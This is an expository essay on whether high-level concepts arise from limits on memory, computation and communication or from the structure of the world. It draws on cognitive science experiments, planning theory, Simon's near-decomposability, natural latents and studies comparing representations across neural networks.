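Whether to respond by looking for a new abstraction depends on a comparison of expected costs. If X is the problem and r a possible new abstraction, the search is worthwhile when

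E[cost of discovering r + cost of solving X with r] < E[cost of solving X without r],

where E now stands for an expected value. Suppose a problem requires 1,000 long multiplications at ten minutes each, about 167 hours of work. A method that cut each one to two minutes would reduce this to about 33 hours, so it would be worth looking for if the mathematician expected to find it in less than about 133 hours.

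Logarithms are one of Aenugu's main examples. They replace multiplication with addition. To multiply two numbers, a person looks up their logarithms in a table, adds them, and looks up the number whose logarithm is the sum. John Napier, who published the method in 1614, complained that long multiplications and divisions were tedious and prone to error. The tables would not have been worth making for one calculation, but other people could use them for any number of calculations. Aenugu's theory allows for this by averaging the savings over all the problems an abstraction helps solve.

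Another example is matrix notation. Three linear equations in three unknowns contain nine coefficients, three unknowns and three constants. A mathematician can write them as Ax = b, where A is the table of coefficients, x the list of unknowns and b the list of constants. This reduces fifteen items to three, so the mathematician can work on the whole system at once, for instance by looking for an inverse of A. The notation is also an abstraction, because A can stand for a table of coefficients of any size.

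Matrix notation supports the argument from memory better than logarithms do. Napier had pen and paper, and he complained about labour and mistakes, not about having too much to keep in mind. Someone with a perfect memory who was slow at arithmetic would have wanted logarithms just as much. Aenugu's inequality covers this case too, because its terms can include the number of operations and search effort as well as demand on memory. Her claim that grouping ideas makes them quicker to search is also about computation.

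The clearest testimony about memory in her paper is from René Descartes, who wrote that to retain relations in memory, or take in many at once, he should express them "by certain characters, the briefest possible".

Aenugu picked historical examples that fit her pattern. A proper test would also count bottlenecks that produced no new abstraction and abstractions that people found without a bottleneck. She acknowledges that nobody has yet established a causal link between boredom and the urge to restructure a problem. She also deliberately leaves open how people find new abstractions, so her theory explains when to start looking but not why the search succeeds.

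### Could the limit have created the concepts?

A small memory may not have created high-level concepts, even if units are as useful as described so far. A doctor who remembered every patient in full detail would still have to decide what was wrong with the next one. She would still have a reason to form the concept of pneumonia, because it identifies what certain earlier cases had in common and what to expect from a new one.

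The forum post also claims that people can create a concept only if they can hold all of its sub-concepts in mind at once. If so, a smaller memory makes concepts more useful but also harder to form. The argument gives no way to tell which effect is larger, so we can't use it to predict whether people with less memory will have more general concepts or just fewer of them.

The best reply for defenders is that usefulness can be a cause when people pass ideas to one another. People repeat and teach what they can remember, so ideas survive if they come in manageable units, and the rest either disappear or change until they do. High-level concepts can therefore spread without anyone seeing their advantage.

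*Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017) showed something like this in an experiment. Each participant learned a set of sequences and then tried to recall them one by one. The next participant had to learn whatever the previous one recalled, including the mistakes. The sequences were not linguistic and nobody used them to communicate, but the sets came to have statistical properties like those of language, which builds its sequences out of reusable parts.

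This supports the argument more directly than the historical cases do, because the structure emerged during the experiment and the wish to communicate cannot explain it. But reusable parts are closer to chunks than to general concepts like "mortgage". Everyone in the chain also had an ordinary human memory, so the experiment does not show what people with larger memories would have produced.

Researchers could test this by starting two chains of learners on the same sequences and giving one chain a distracting task that takes up working memory. If the limit creates structure, the distracted chain should end up with more reusable parts for the same number of distinct sequences. If it only ends up with fewer distinct sequences, the reduced memory hindered learning without creating structure.

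## The case that limited time, computation and communication give rise to high-level concepts

Concepts in general may save labour rather than memory, as Napier's logarithms did. People might need them mainly because thinking takes time and effort and because ideas are hard to communicate. This view belongs to resource rationality, an approach that holds that minds make the best use of limited time and computation.

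### Three human limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that three limits shape the problems human minds have to solve. People have limited time, a single brain with fixed computing power, and no way to copy its contents into another brain.

People have limited time, so they must learn from few examples. A lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and some things, such as how to recognize a tiger, have to be learned from far fewer than thousands of examples for a person to survive. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, had over 400 billion tokens of training text, which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of non-stop talking. To learn from so much less data, people need good inductive biases, meaning anything besides the data that affects what a learner concludes.

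This leads to abstraction. Someone who has seen only one tiger has to ignore the exact pattern of its stripes to recognize the next. They would have to do this even with unlimited memory, because they have seen too few examples.

Limited computation leads people to break problems into parts and to reuse partial solutions. Limited communication leads to teaching, language, writing and institutions such as scientific journals, which let people build on more work than one person could do in a lifetime. The limits also make each other worse, because people who are short of time can't increase their brain's computing power, and getting help from others requires slow communication.

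Griffiths thinks that subgoals, the intermediate states a planner aims at on the way to a final goal, are only a consequence of limited computation, because a planner with enough computation could plan every step to the end. Early AI researchers copied subgoals, which can seem necessary for intelligence, from human problem-solving.

Subgoals can greatly reduce the number of sequences a planner has to consider. A planner with three options at each of twelve steps faces 3¹², or 531,441, possible sequences. If she knows two places she must pass through, one after four steps and one after eight, she has three four-step problems with 81 sequences each, or 243 in total.

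Griffiths also compares two ways of solving a Rubik's cube. Researchers have used computers to show that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and aim at subgoals such as completing one side.

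This example is not clear-cut, because a lookup table replaces computation with memory. Someone who thought slowly but had memorized the whole table could solve any cube in at most 20 moves without subgoals. People use the booklet because they can't memorize the table or compute the moves without it.

To describe the trade-off, Griffiths uses rational metareasoning, an idea from AI research about how to choose a way of thinking. If c is one way of thinking about a decision, the best c is the one that maximizes

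expected value of the action that c leads to − cost(c).

Suppose a full search finds a route worth 10 and takes 4 units of effort, while planning with subgoals finds a route worth 8 and takes 1. Subtracting effort from value gives 6 for the full search and 7 for subgoals, so planning with subgoals is better overall even though its route is worse. But cost(c) can include memory use as well as time, so the formula alone can't show which limit matters more.

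### Searching a hierarchy

Someone looking for one of 1,024 concepts in a flat list may have to check all of them. Suppose the concepts are instead sorted into four groups, each group is split into four, and so on until every group contains four single concepts. The search then has log₄ 1,024 = 5 levels with at most four checks at each, so 20 checks are enough. In general, searching N concepts in a hierarchy with C branches at each level takes at most C × log_C N checks.

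| Branches (C) | Levels | Most checks | Average checks if the search stops at each match | Group labels to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 1,022 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 | 340 |
| 32 | 2 | 64 | 33 | 32 |
| 1,024 (flat list) | 1 | 1,024 | 512.5 | 0 |

Aenugu uses the same formula to argue that a small working memory is an advantage. If people can search among only C concepts at a time, they have to organize their concepts in a hierarchy, which greatly reduces the computation needed to search them. She points out that the brain runs on only about 20 watts of power.

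The formula shows that a hierarchy greatly reduces searching, but not that limited memory is the cause. C is the number of branches, and someone who could consider 32 concepts at once could still use groups of four. They would have good reason to, because groups of four require 20 checks, while groups of 32 require 64. Smaller groups also mean more labels to store, as the last column shows, so a searcher with more memory is even better able to use them.

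The hierarchy would lose its advantage if someone could compare all 1,024 concepts at once with the effort of a single check, because the flat list would then take one check and the four-way hierarchy five. Aenugu could still be right that the limit pushed people to build hierarchies sooner than they otherwise would have, but that is a historical claim that the formula can't settle.

Computer files show that hierarchy is useful even when nothing is forgotten. Shneiderman (1974), in *A Model for Optimizing Indexed File Structures*, worked out the best sizes for indexes that lead to further indexes. The computer stores every record, but well-chosen indexes greatly reduce the work of finding one. The best size for each index depends on how much work a lookup takes at each level.

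Psychologists have used similar arithmetic to ask how large a group should be. A person who stops as soon as they find a match checks (C + 1)/2 items per level on average, so the expected total is

(C + 1)/2 × log_C N.

This is smallest when C is about 3.59, whatever the value of N. Cowan credits the figure to a 1972 paper by Dirlam and notes that it is close to the number of items working memory seems to hold.

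In 1987 MacGregor asked when it is worth grouping a list. In a flat list of eight letters, a person looking for one letter, who stops on finding it, checks 4.5 letters on average. If the list is split into two groups of four, the person checks an average of 1.5 groups and then 2.5 letters, or 4 in total. With four letters the flat list is better, taking 2.5 checks on average, compared with 3 for two groups of two.

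Suppose n items are arranged either in a flat list or in √n groups of √n items each. Checking every group and then every item in the right group takes 2√n checks, which is fewer than the n checks for the whole list only if n is more than 4. If the search stops at each match, it takes an average of √n + 1 checks with groups and (n + 1)/2 with the list, so grouping requires fewer checks only when n is above 5.83.

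Cowan offers these results as possible reasons why people evolved such a small working memory. If so, the effort of searching would explain both the small memory and the small groups, and the memory limit would not be the original cause of the hierarchy. But the best group size may match the memory limit of four only by coincidence. The calculations assume that a check is equally difficult at every level, which Cowan calls untested. Groups of four also have only a slight advantage, averaging 12.5 checks compared with about 15 for groups of two or eight.

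The arithmetic also holds only if people can tell from a group's label whether the item they want is inside. Johnson, a psychologist at Ohio State University, had people memorize nine consonants in groups of three, such as SBJ FQL ZNG, and then asked whether particular letters were in the sequence. Their response times suggested that they went through the letters in order and stopped at the match, retrieving each group while scanning the one before it. They had little choice, because nobody can tell whether a group like this contains a J without checking its letters. Someone searching for "trout" among familiar categories can skip "furniture" at once, so abstract categories let people skip most of a list, while chunks just make the list easier to remember.

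Hierarchies can help people find words in long-term memory. Bower, Clark and colleagues (1969), in *Hierarchical Retrieval Schemes in Recall of Categorized Word Lists*, found that people recalled words from nested categories two to three times better when the words were arranged in a hierarchy than when they were in random order. The advantage was smaller when people only had to recognize the words, which is consistent with the hierarchy mainly helping people find them.

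In *Why hierarchical retrieval schemes do not facilitate recall*, Mathews, Lee and Coursey had 30 students learn 128 words, using either 32 categories or eight large categories with four smaller ones in each. By the arithmetic above, finding a word takes up to 36 checks in the first arrangement and 16 in the second. Recall was high with both, and the extra level of categories did not improve it. This result is only weak evidence against the arithmetic, because the number of words people recall doesn't measure how much searching they did.

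### Planning at several levels of detail

Planners have more to gain from hierarchy than people searching a list, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The computer scientist Richard Korf showed in 1987 that a good set of abstraction levels can cut the number of states a planner searches from n to roughly log n. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under the right conditions, the search grows in proportion to the length of the solution instead of exponentially.

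A traveller might plan hierarchically by choosing which cities to pass through, then the trains between them, and then the walk to each platform. Bacchus and Yang work out the effort this takes in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. Let b be the number of options at each step, k the number of steps that fill each gap in the plan, and n the number of levels. The finished plan has kⁿ steps, so finding it directly takes about b^(kⁿ) checks. A hierarchical planner fills one gap at the top level, k gaps at the next and k² at the one after that, and each gap takes about bᵏ checks.

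If b, k and n all equal 3, the finished plan has 27 steps. Finding it directly takes about 7.6 trillion checks, while the hierarchical planner makes 27 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 351 checks.

The saving is this large only if every gap is short and independent of the others. Filling a gap as long as the whole plan is as hard as solving the original problem. If three gaps of three steps affect one another, the planner has to fill them together, which takes 3⁹ = 19,683 checks instead of 81.

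The abstract plan also has to be workable, since the traveller's list of cities is useless if there is no way to get from one to the next. Bacchus and Yang say that a hierarchy has the "downward refinement property" if, whenever a problem has a solution, a planner can fill in the details of any abstract plan without going back to change it. Hierarchies for many real problems lack this property. In experiments with two planning programs, abstraction sometimes made the search less efficient.

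Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, calculated how the benefit of abstraction depends on the chance that an abstract plan can be turned into a working detailed plan. Abstraction speeds up the search considerably if that chance is very high, and also if it is very low, because most bad plans then fail early. In between, it may not help, because a planner can work through several levels of detail before discovering that a plan fails.

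Hierarchy may also do little for a planner who needs the best possible plan. One way to find that plan is to first solve a relaxed version of the problem, such as a road map that ignores one-way restrictions, and use the result to guide the real search. But Valtorta (2018) shows that if the planner solves the relaxed version by searching still more relaxed ones, finding the best plan takes no less work overall, unless a relaxed problem can be solved faster by a method other than search. This restriction matters less to people because they usually settle for a good plan, as the cube solvers do with their 50 moves.

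Even when computation is scarce, high-level planning is therefore worthwhile only if the problem can be divided into short, nearly independent pieces.

### How people simplify problems

People seem to simplify problems in order to plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Ho and colleagues had people move a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze contained several obstacles, only some of which mattered to the choice of route. The researchers' model scores each simplified version of a maze by how good a route it leads to, minus a penalty for every obstacle it includes. Including an obstacle that makes no difference to the route therefore lowers the score.

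After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles the model would include, and participants in further experiments also remembered those obstacles better. The model still helped explain participants' answers after the researchers controlled for other explanations, such as how close an obstacle was to the route or whether someone would come across it while searching the full maze.

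People don't need to memorize a maze that stays in view, so a tendency to ignore parts of it suggests that they are saving mental effort as well as memory. But the model applies a penalty for each obstacle a person represents, and that penalty could equally reflect the load on working memory or the effort of thinking about the obstacle.

Correa and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, measured computation more directly. In their model, a good subgoal reduces the computation needed to find a route without making the route much longer. They analysed 11,117 small networks of places and found that the model's predictions differed from those of two other theories of ideal subgoals. They then tested 806 people on 30 of the networks. People's choices of subgoal fitted the new model better than either of the other theories.

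The simple rule of picking the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes fitted the choices even better. Correa and colleagues' model justifies the rule, since such places tend to make good subgoals, but people could follow it without weighing the time or effort involved. A particular place on a map is also not a general concept, though it becomes more like one when the planner thinks of it as a kind of place, as in "first get to a station".

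### When a rule is worth learning

*Compression-Driven Abstraction Under Limited Inference* puts storage and computation into one formula. It starts from minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. It then adds a charge for the inference needed to use the rule:

total cost = length of the rule + length of what remains + cost of inference.

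Suppose it takes 10 bits to store each case separately, while a general rule takes 200 bits to state and leaves 2 bits per case unexplained. Judged by length alone, the rule is better once there are more than 25 cases. If the computation needed to apply it counts as 3 more bits per case, the rule is better only when there are more than 40 cases. If that computation counts as 8 more bits per case, storing the cases separately is always better.

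The paper derives thresholds of this sort for rules, chunks and symmetries. These would explain why someone might store cases one by one for a long time and then suddenly switch to a rule, even though their memory and computing power haven't changed. The theory also assumes that people consider only the few most promising representations, so they can miss a better one. Its simulations are minimal, and although they reproduce some expected patterns, they don't show that people choose between representations in this way.

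The formula complicates the computational view, because limited computation can favour storing particular cases over general rules if the rules are slow to use. Children learn that seven eights are 56 so that they don't have to add up seven eights every time. But searching through what is stored also takes time, and some AI programs have spent more time searching their stored rules than the rules saved.

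### Passing ideas from person to person

Because people can't copy concepts directly into one another's minds, learners have to reconstruct them from a usually small sample of what others say and do. Griffiths cites work by the linguist Simon Kirby and others suggesting that this is why languages are compositional, meaning that speakers build expressions from reusable parts.

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) tested the idea with artificial languages in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*. They used 27 pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion, and gave each picture a random string of syllables as its first name. The first participant studied the names of 14 pictures and then named all 27. The next participant learned from those answers, and so on for ten generations.

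In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn by losing distinctions. One ended up with a single word for everything that moved horizontally. The researchers then repeated the experiment but removed duplicate names before passing a language on. This time, the names developed meaningful parts. In one language, the beginning of a name gave the colour, the middle gave the shape and the end gave the motion, so a learner could work out the name of a picture they had never seen.

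A perfect memory would not have removed the pressure for such patterns. Someone who remembered all 14 names would still have had to guess the other 13, and guessing well requires a system. By contrast, participants in the 2017 experiment with chains of remembered sequences only had to repeat what they had studied, so the structure could come from the limits of memory.

Communication alone does not seem to be enough either. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues had pairs of people communicate in artificial languages. The languages developed reusable parts when new pairs kept replacing the old ones, but when the same two people continued throughout, they kept separate names without such parts. They had time to learn each name, and no newcomer had to learn the language from them.

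Griffiths describes another way that passing on ideas could improve them. In this account, each person holds one hypothesis, and the next generation tends to learn from people whose hypotheses explained the evidence well. The population as a whole then approximates Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs, although nobody considers more than one hypothesis. A widespread concept probably has to fit the evidence, which this process favours, and be easy to learn, which Kirby's chains favour.

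### Telling memory and computation apart

Memory and computation are hard to separate because each can often replace the other. Suppose a program is looking for a solution ten steps away, with three options at each step. It can explore every position one step away, then every position two steps away, and so on, which means remembering up to 59,049 positions at once. Or it can follow one path at a time to a fixed depth, remember only that path, and start again with a greater depth if no path reaches a solution. The second method examines up to about 133,000 positions, compared with about 89,000 for the first, but has to remember only about ten at once.

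The same problem affects experiments on people. A distracting task that fills working memory also slows thinking, because people have to work out again what they forgot. A time limit also strains memory, because it leaves less time to rehearse. If either one changes how people simplify a problem, it is unclear which limit was responsible.

The two views lead to different predictions in some cases. An experiment that lets some people take notes could also give some people more time. Notes should matter more if concepts mainly save working memory, and extra time should matter more if concepts mainly save computation. On the computational view, people with an hour to study a maze that stays in view should attend to more of its irrelevant obstacles than people with ten seconds.

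Learners with plenty of memory but little computation, or the reverse, would provide a clearer test. For a slow thinker with a huge memory, the memory view predicts few high-level concepts. The computational view predicts many remembered answers, but also hierarchies for finding them and subgoals for new problems. For a very fast thinker with a tiny memory, the memory view predicts many high-level concepts and the computational view predicts few, because the thinker might work everything out from basic facts each time, as the second search program does.

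## The case that concepts follow the structure of the world

The concept of pneumonia would be useful even to a doctor with a perfect memory, and it seems to follow a division that already exists in the world. If most high-level concepts are like this, capable learners should form them whatever their memory limits.

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic reasons for expecting the world to have such divisions. Simon noticed that complicated things usually consist of parts that have parts of their own. Atoms make up molecules, cells make up tissues and organs, and families make up villages. He explained why with a story about two watchmakers.

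### The two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora puts together stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these groups into a larger one, and then joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. If a call interrupts him, he loses only his work on the current group. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small groups, 10 larger ones and the watch itself).

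Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding each part. Tempus then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of adding all 1,000 parts without an interruption, or about 44 in a million. Hora has a 0.99¹⁰ chance of completing a ten-part assembly, or about nine in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

An exact calculation gives about half that. To finish an assembly of n parts, a watchmaker has to add, on average,

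(1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1)/p

parts, counting those he loses. This comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus. For Hora it is 10.6 per assembly, or 1,174 for the whole watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's shortcut counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average loss from an interruption, although a completed assembly takes ten. His point survives the correction easily.

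The same formula shows how much the size of the groups matters.

| Parts in each assembly | Assemblies per watch | Average parts added per watch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 999 | 2,028 |
| 4 | 333 | 1,366 |
| 10 | 111 | 1,174 |
| 28 | 37 | 1,202 |
| 112 | 9 | 1,874 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 million |

The best size here is about 14, but anything from four to 28 is nearly as good. If interruptions were ten times as frequent, the best size would be about five. The best size depends on how easily unfinished things fall apart, not on the watchmaker's memory.

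Simon thought the watchmaker argument also applied to nature, where parts come together by chance. Stable combinations last long enough to become parts of something larger, and the rest break up. Complex things therefore have time to evolve if they consist of stable smaller things, but not if they would have to come together all at once. He warned against taking the numbers seriously as estimates for biology, because the assumptions are unrealistic. He expected the numbers to understate the advantage of hierarchy.

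He made a similar point about solving problems. A thief faces a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying combinations blindly would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts. The clicks give the thief ten subgoals. Griffiths traces subgoals to limited computation, but this example shows that they also depend on the problem, because without the clicks the thief would have no subgoals, however much he needed them.

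### Rooms and cubicles

A group of parts is useful as a unit of thought only if someone can ignore most of what goes on inside it. Simon used the example of a building to explain when this is possible. The building's outside walls let no heat through, and the walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators. Each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that hardly slow the heat.

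Suppose two rooms each have two equal cubicles. The first room's cubicles start at 14 and 18 degrees, and the second's at 22 and 30. A few hours later, both cubicles in the first room are at about 16 degrees and both in the second are at about 26. After several days, the whole building is at about 21.

Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. Over a short time, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over a longer time, the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature will change.

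Very few imaginable systems have this property, but Simon argued that a great many real ones do. Breaking the bonds between the atoms of a molecule typically takes eight to ten times as much energy as breaking the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another. People in a company generally deal more with colleagues in their own department than with those in other departments.

"Room temperature" in this building is a simple high-level concept. It ignores the differences between a room's cubicles and gives one temperature for all of them, which an equation can combine with the temperatures of other rooms. It would be useful even to someone who remembered every thermometer reading. A building with 100 rooms of ten cubicles each has 499,500 pairs of cubicles but only 4,950 pairs of rooms, so the same readings give much better estimates of how fast heat flows between each pair of rooms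 than between each pair of cubicles.

One drawback of a hierarchy is that it leaves out connections between the details of different parts. Simon thought this explained why untrained people draw faces badly. They draw an outline, add eyes, a nose and a mouth, and then fill in details such as pupils and lashes. They miss the relations between details of different features, which a trained artist gets right.

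A learner with unlimited readings and computing power could track every cubicle and lose nothing. So near-decomposability makes high-level concepts available, but the learner needs another reason to use them, such as having too little data to learn every detail.

Simon also considered that the world might look hierarchical only because people fail to notice, or can't understand, the parts that are not. Analysing a complex system without a hierarchy might take more memory or computation than people have. He left the question open, although he thought his argument about evolution was at least half the truth.

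Social hierarchies are especially weak evidence here because human limits help to create them. Simon pointed out that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time, which limits how many people they can deal with directly. A company's division into departments may therefore reflect the limits of the people in it. Molecules and cells are better evidence because they had parts long before anyone thought about them.

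### Concepts that different minds can share

John Wentworth, an AI safety theorist, has proposed a modern version of this idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world contains high-level summaries that a wide variety of minds will learn to use. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes part of the idea precise enough to prove theorems about it.

They start with latent variables, which are quantities that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The bias of a loaded die is an example. Call the latent variable Λ and two observations X₁ and X₂. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

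- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough on its own to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

In practice, both conditions usually hold only approximately. Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 1,000 times and treats the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the rest as X₂. The die's bias meets the mediation condition, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first. It comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, because each half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias.

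Other summaries of the rolls fail one of the conditions. The exact sequence of the first 500 rolls isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from the second 500. Either half may be enough to tell whether the die strongly favours six, but that fact doesn't mediate between the halves, because it leaves out what both show about the other five faces.

Temperature is a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to measure the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region are almost no help in predicting those in a distant one.

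The first theorem is that anyone who knows a latent that meets the mediation condition can work out any latent that meets the redundancy condition. If each observation alone determines a latent, that latent is information the two observations share. Everything they share passes through the mediator, so the mediator must contain it. Two natural latents for the same observations therefore determine each other, and are the same concept in different units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

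The theorem also covers approximate cases. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and noting whether heads or tails came up more often, then doing the same again. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that first result.

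The second theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent can be calculated from whatever latent Bob uses. She can be sure of this only if hers is a natural latent. Bob might use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since either meets the mediation condition, so Alice's latent has to be calculable from each observation alone. This is the redundancy condition.

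This proof shows that the theorem does not imply that all capable learners form the same concepts. A learner with a perfect memory and no high-level concepts meets all the theorem's assumptions. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he is remembering all 500 rolls. Alice can calculate the bias from his records, but Bob may never have thought of it.

Wentworth and Lorell say their main aim was not to explain why minds converge, but they suggest two reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that meets the mediation condition, so a learner with a bottleneck somewhere between what it observes and what it predicts will tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that meets the redundancy condition, so it suits a learner whose conclusions must not depend on any single input. Only the first reason depends on the learner's limits, so the second would apply even to a learner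 with unlimited memory.

The theorems also depend on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions about the observations and divide them up in the same way, and each one's latents must explain all of the connection between the observations. Natural latents do not always exist. Two brothers tend to have similar heights because of their parents' genes, but nobody could work out those genes from one brother's height. Dice and gases are convenient examples because both conditions nearly hold. The theorems do not establish how many everyday concepts are like temperature rather than the brothers' genes.

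### Do neural networks agree?

If concepts follow the structure of the world, capable learners with different limits should arrive at the same ones. Comparing people with one another is a weak test of this, because people also share the same kind of memory. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have a good idea of what a word could mean before they hear it. This suggests that many concepts come before language, but it doesn't show how much the world and the human brain each shape them.

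Neural networks differ much more in size and design than human brains do. If limits push learners towards shared concepts, bigger networks should need those concepts less. If the concepts instead follow the structure of the world, bigger and better networks should have more similar concepts.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks do agree more. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive. A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure which items it places close together. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues found each item's k nearest neighbours in both and calculated the share that matched. If k is 10 and the networks have three neighbours in common, the item's score is 0.3.

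"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks represented images in more similar ways. It then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented as similar.

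Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this convergence. Each extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer are left for a network that can do many things. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, while two small ones may learn different approximations. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks, which again leaves fewer possible solutions. In this account, limits on networks' size make their representations differ more.

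### Testing the agreement again

Two problems can make large networks look more alike than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise by chance when a network uses longer lists of numbers. Large networks also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers makes a close match by chance more likely.

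To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together, and reran the whole comparison after each shuffle. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely reached. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models this way.

The correction greatly weakened the evidence from measures that compare the overall pattern of similarities. On one of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed at about 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

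The original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. In such a small collection, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with larger collections, using one vision model and one language model for the main test. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, the score was 0.135. With 15 million pairs, it was 0.008, which is less than one shared neighbour for every ten items. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

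For example, a vision model searching millions of pictures for one similar to a picture of a car may find a car photographed from the same angle. A language model given the picture's caption may find a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match.

The disagreement was mostly about such details. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest one per cent of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. They also averaged all the pictures in each category and compared how models arranged the categories. Vision and language models had a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Longer captions made the two kinds of model more similar, but with little further gain after 100 to 250 words.

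This is a problem for the claim that all networks are approaching one representation of reality. It matters less for the claim that they form the same high-level concepts, because a concept such as "car" doesn't depend on the angle of the photograph. Broad agreement on categories, with different details inside them, is roughly what we should expect if concepts follow the structure of the world.

The trend with ability that Huh and colleagues found has become less clear, though. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with the vision model levelled off. When they used two measures closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued.

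*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked at structure beyond close neighbours. The study linked all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of connections, as one might connect towns with as little road as possible, and counted the links that two networks shared. After the same correction for chance, larger models generally shared more links, so the agreement is not limited to close neighbours.

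The agreement weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. Their strictness setting, τ, gives a shared link a weight of

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1 but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. The stricter settings therefore require almost identical distances, and it is not surprising that networks fail to meet them. People who agree that dogs are more like wolves than like fish might also fail if they had to say by exactly how much.

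Whether networks converge thus depends on what counts as the same, a point that *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes in general terms. Some standards are so loose that almost any two large networks would meet them on a small set of examples, while others are so strict that networks of different widths could hardly ever meet them. For high-level concepts, a reasonable standard is whether the networks group things in the same way, and by that standard the evidence for convergence is moderately good.

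It is harder to say why networks agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that they might share statistical patterns, some of them accidental, without having found the real structure of the world. They could also agree because their training data is very similar.

### Right answers for other reasons

Two systems can agree on which things belong together and still have different concepts. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how people and language models balance compression against meaning. Someone who hears "There was a large brown Labrador barking loudly near the playground" might remember only "big scary dog near kids", which saves space but loses the breed and the colour.

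The language models' categories were broadly similar to people's, but the models compressed more and missed finer distinctions, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. If the world alone determined how much detail a concept should keep, we would expect people and models to keep similar amounts. The result also counts against a simple memory theory, which predicts that people would compress more because they can hold so little in mind. The paper describes its measures as only a rough proxy that doesn't capture every side of human abstraction.

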